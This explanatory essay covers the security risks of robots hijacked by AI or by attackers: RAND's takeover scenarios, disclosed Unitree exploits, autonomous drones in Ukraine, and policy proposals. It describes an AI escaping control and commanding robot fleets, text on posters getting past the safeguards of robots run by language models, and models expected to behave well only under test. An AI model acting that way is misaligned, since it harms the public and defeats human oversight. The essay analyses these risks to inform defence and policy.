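They note that robots, counting driverless cars, drones and warehouse vehicles, far outnumber the civilian and military staff of the US federal government, who would have to protect the country from them. Robots are also computers, so someone who hacks their software can make them act. Today an attacker would have to plan those actions in detail. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any intellectual task a person can, might hack many robots at once, and each robot could then work out for itself how to carry out an order.

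The harm would depend on the attacker. A criminal might use a hijacked drone to stalk someone, and a terrorist group might stage a series of assaults. In the worst case, a hostile state or an AI system that had escaped human control would direct robots across the country. Vermeer and colleagues imagine an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach in which hijacked drones and vehicles strike fuel stores and block the roads to emergency crews. The attack would endanger a million people and disrupt a third of the country's container shipping capacity. Repairs might be slow if robots had replaced human repair workers, because nobody would trust the robots after an attack.

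The warning applies to some robots much more than others. A driverless car already steers well enough to be a weapon, so new software could make it one overnight, but no update could do that to a humanoid with weak hands and a short battery life. The most dangerous robot the paper describes would combine mobility, dexterous hands and an onboard computer powerful enough to run AGI. No humanoid has yet shown all three. The paper gives no estimate of how likely an attack is.

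The need for an onboard computer may offer less protection than it seems to. GPT-6 Astra operated a robot arm by exchanging images and commands with it, and an AI system could do that from a distant data centre. It would then need a reliable connection to each robot, which defenders could try to cut.

### Robots that strangers have taken over

Security researchers have already shown that outsiders can take control of commercial robots. Most of the public cases involve Unitree's humanoids and robot dogs. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) describes an apparent backdoor in Unitree's Go1 robot dog that let anyone spy on customers around the world.

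In September 2025, two researchers disclosed a flaw that gave an attacker complete control of several Unitree models, including two humanoids. A compromised robot could then take over others nearby on its own. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) calls it the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid that the magazine knows of. The researchers had contacted Unitree in May, but the company stopped answering in July. After they went public, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes. A British police force was testing one of the affected models at the time.

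That attack had to start within wireless range of a robot. *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk by Qu, Xu and Xiao at a hacker congress in December 2025, reported a flaw in Unitree's cloud service that let them take over any G1 humanoid connected to the internet. This is the closest real case to the scenario RAND fears, because a single weakness exposed a whole fleet.

*Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the researcher Olivier Laflamme spent about three months on the G1 and found new ways to gain full control of it. Owners of one version still had no confirmed update that fixed both flaws when The Hacker News published *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* in late August 2026.

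All of these were demonstrations by researchers, not criminal attacks. They don't show that Unitree is worse than its competitors, since researchers choose its robots partly because they are affordable and easy to buy. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded a robot security company, told IEEE Spectrum that other manufacturers ignore warnings too.

Robots that use language models have another weakness, because an attacker can mislead them without breaking into any system. Alt and colleagues cite trials with real robots in which text on posters and bags got past safeguards in different lighting and from different angles.

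### Drones and ground robots in Ukraine

Armies have gone much further than factories in giving robots dangerous work. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says drones account for 95 percent of battlefield strikes, and he wants an "Army of Robots" as well (Thomas, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, 2026).

Ground robots completed 31,398 missions for Ukraine in October 2026, more than four times as many as in January, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The great majority were simple supply runs, but some robots also fight. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced in April that robots and drones had captured a Russian position without infantry, and that the Russians there had surrendered. Reuters' *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* reports that one Ukrainian corps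 wants ground robots to replace about a third of its frontline troops by the end of the year.

People still steer most of these ground robots. Reuters watched operators with handheld controllers fire a robot's machine gun at a line of trees. Remote control keeps the operator out of danger, but a soldier still decides whether to fire and can refuse. The soldier loses that choice only if the robot picks its own targets.

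Jamming pushes armies in that direction, because a drone that has lost its radio link must either finish the job alone or fail. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) describes a guidance module, costing $50 to $100, that steers a small drone over the last stretch to its target. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute, such guidance raises the hit rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. If *p* is the chance of a hit, an army needs 1/*p* drones per hit on average, so taking the middle of each range gives

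1/0.15 ≈ 7 drones before and 1/0.75 ≈ 1.3 after.

CSIS found that no system in Ukraine handled everything from finding a target to striking it. Part of its evidence dates from 2024, and newer drones come closer to doing so. Experts quoted in Teslova's *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (2026) say Ukraine launches its Hornet drones towards an area that may be over 100 miles away, where the drones identify and follow military targets themselves. People still choose the area, but it is less clear whether anyone approves each strike. Public information often doesn't settle this, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

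An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* doesn't expect drone operators to disappear even in the medium term, because a drone that wandered off course on a long flight might attack its own side or civilians. Zelenskyy, however, has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as next year (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

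### Why a weapon needs less skill than a mechanic

An attack drone has to fly to a target and hit it. Flying involves almost none of the contact that makes manipulation hard, and the drone has nothing left to control after it hits the target. Cameras capture nearly all the information it needs. Developers trained the Hornet drone on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment, whereas a robot mechanic would need recordings of force and touch, and very few exist.

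Weapons can also fail often and still be useful. If each drone has a 75 percent chance of hitting, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of three will hit is

1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98 percent.

A robot mechanic has much less room for error than the drone, because one mistake it can't undo may ruin a long job. The drone can therefore be much closer to good enough for its single task, even if it is far less reliable at that task than the mechanic is at each step.

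Some military work does need more skill. The deputy commander of a robot unit told Reuters that ground robots struggle with obstacles and can't clear a building or a trench as infantry can. They also need people to maintain them. In late 2025 a remote-controlled robot with a machine gun reportedly held a position for 45 days, but it needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, or about 22 times in all (Kirichenko, 2026, *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*). Driving is improving faster. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) reports that a robot drove nearly 20 kilometres without an operator's help, along a route that soldiers had scanned beforehand.

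Someone who seized power with an army like this would need fewer soldiers than past plotters did, but the mechanics could still refuse to load and repair the machines. The mechanics might have only a few days to refuse before it was too late to make a difference, because drones could kill many people before needing service.

### Standards, cables and human jobs

RAND's first proposal is to design robots to be safe and then require a set level of security. Vermeer and colleagues think applying existing good practice properly could deal with much of the risk. The Unitree cases support this view, because a competent outside review before sale would probably have caught some of the flaws. One objection is that no standard can keep out every attacker. Another is that security standards protect the owner from outsiders, so they do nothing when the owner is planning a coup.

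Alt and colleagues explain that current safety rules for robots are designed to prevent harmful collisions and don't cover other dangers, such as a robot handing a knife to a toddler. The European Union's AI Act treats most advanced robots as high-risk, but engineers don't yet have good ways to meet its requirements for monitoring and human oversight.

RAND also suggests limiting remote updates. A robot would accept new software only while at rest and connected by cable to an authorised charging station, and would ignore wireless signals except from approved sources. This would have blocked attacks that spread from robot to robot by radio. It would not stop an update that an attacker had corrupted at the manufacturer, because the robot would still receive it by cable. The rule could also interfere with an emergency shutdown, so RAND would keep an encrypted channel for authorised human controllers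 and a receiver for stop signals, although each of these exceptions gives attackers another way to reach the robot.

Other proposals would limit what a robot can do. Designers would include only the strength, sensors and computing power that the job requires, so that a hacked vacuum cleaner could do little besides vacuum. AGI would not run inside mobile robots, and it couldn't write or install their control software without a person's approval and supervision. This last rule would restrict research as well as products, since coding agents already write and test robot policies without supervision. Vermeer and colleagues concede that companies could comply with the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose, and that inspectors would struggle to check so many machines.

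Governments could also reserve some physical work for people. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* asks whether people could make AI systems more reliant on them, but doesn't say how. One way would be to require human crews at the power stations and chip factories that AI systems need. The crews would have to do real work, because people who only watch a screen gradually lose the skill to take over. Such a law would raise costs, and a country that passed it alone might fall behind others. If the crews were small, an AI system or a dictator could also coerce them.

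A cheaper step would be to track how much of the AI supply chain still needs people, as Cotra proposes. This could show when a strike or a shutdown was about to stop being effective. But companies may not want to disclose how their factories work, and a detailed map of the most important jobs would also help an attacker. Tracking would protect people only if governments had decided beforehand what to do at a given level of automation.

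The obvious rule for weapons is that a person must approve each attack. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the countries in the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons within two years, but left open whether it would be binding. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and any one country can block a decision, according to *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026). The Red Cross wants a ban on weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, with limits on the rest.

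### The price of holding back

The main objection to the stricter proposals is that people want what robots can do. Alt and colleagues, who founded their lab because they fear robots, expect them to make houses, medicines and food much cheaper and to help elderly and disabled people live independently. RAND's paper finds few if any ways to restrict general-purpose robots without an economic cost, because the abilities that make a robot useful are the ones an attacker would exploit.

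Two of the paper's recommendations are in tension. It recommends that designers justify every added capability, but also that the United States consider building up its robot industry so that China doesn't dominate the market. The concern about China is reasonable, since a country that buys most of its robots from a rival gives that rival a chance to spy on it or sabotage it. But a race to build more robots makes it hard to show restraint in adding capabilities.

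The military objection is even harder to answer. The deputy commander who spoke to Reuters, a former infantryman, said that many of his friends would still be alive if ground robots had been common earlier in the war. Ukraine is short of soldiers, and no government in that position is likely to give up a machine that carries ammunition under fire because a similar one might someday serve a dictator. It might accept a narrower rule, such as keeping a person in charge of each strike, but even that would put its forces at a disadvantage when jamming cuts the link to the operator.

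### Does slow robotics buy time?

If robots stay weak for another decade, people will have longer to correct their mistakes with AI. An AI system that behaved badly would alarm workers it still depended on. Researchers could use the time to work on unsolved problems, such as how to test robots realistically. Alt and colleagues expect advanced models to detect when they are in a simulator and behave well only for the test, while realistic trials are expensive and can't ethically include many dangerous situations. Vermeer and colleagues add that robot designs are easier and cheaper to change before millions of copies are in use.

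Officials may take slow progress in robotics as a reason to do nothing, even though an AI could cause some catastrophes with only human helpers or a computer network. Drones became deadly years before any robot could connect the cables in a PC case, so waiting for robots to master mechanical work before worrying about robot armies would have meant waiting too long. The delay may also end abruptly if developers overcome the shortage of training data.

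A government would reduce the risk more by limiting the number of robots than by holding back their software. If factories kept building robots while the software was held back, one breakthrough or theft could make all of those robots capable at once. If the number of robots were limited, even a brilliant AI system would have to wait for factories to build more. Inspectors can also count robots more easily than they can judge software. But manufacturers and armies would lose the most from a limit on robot numbers.
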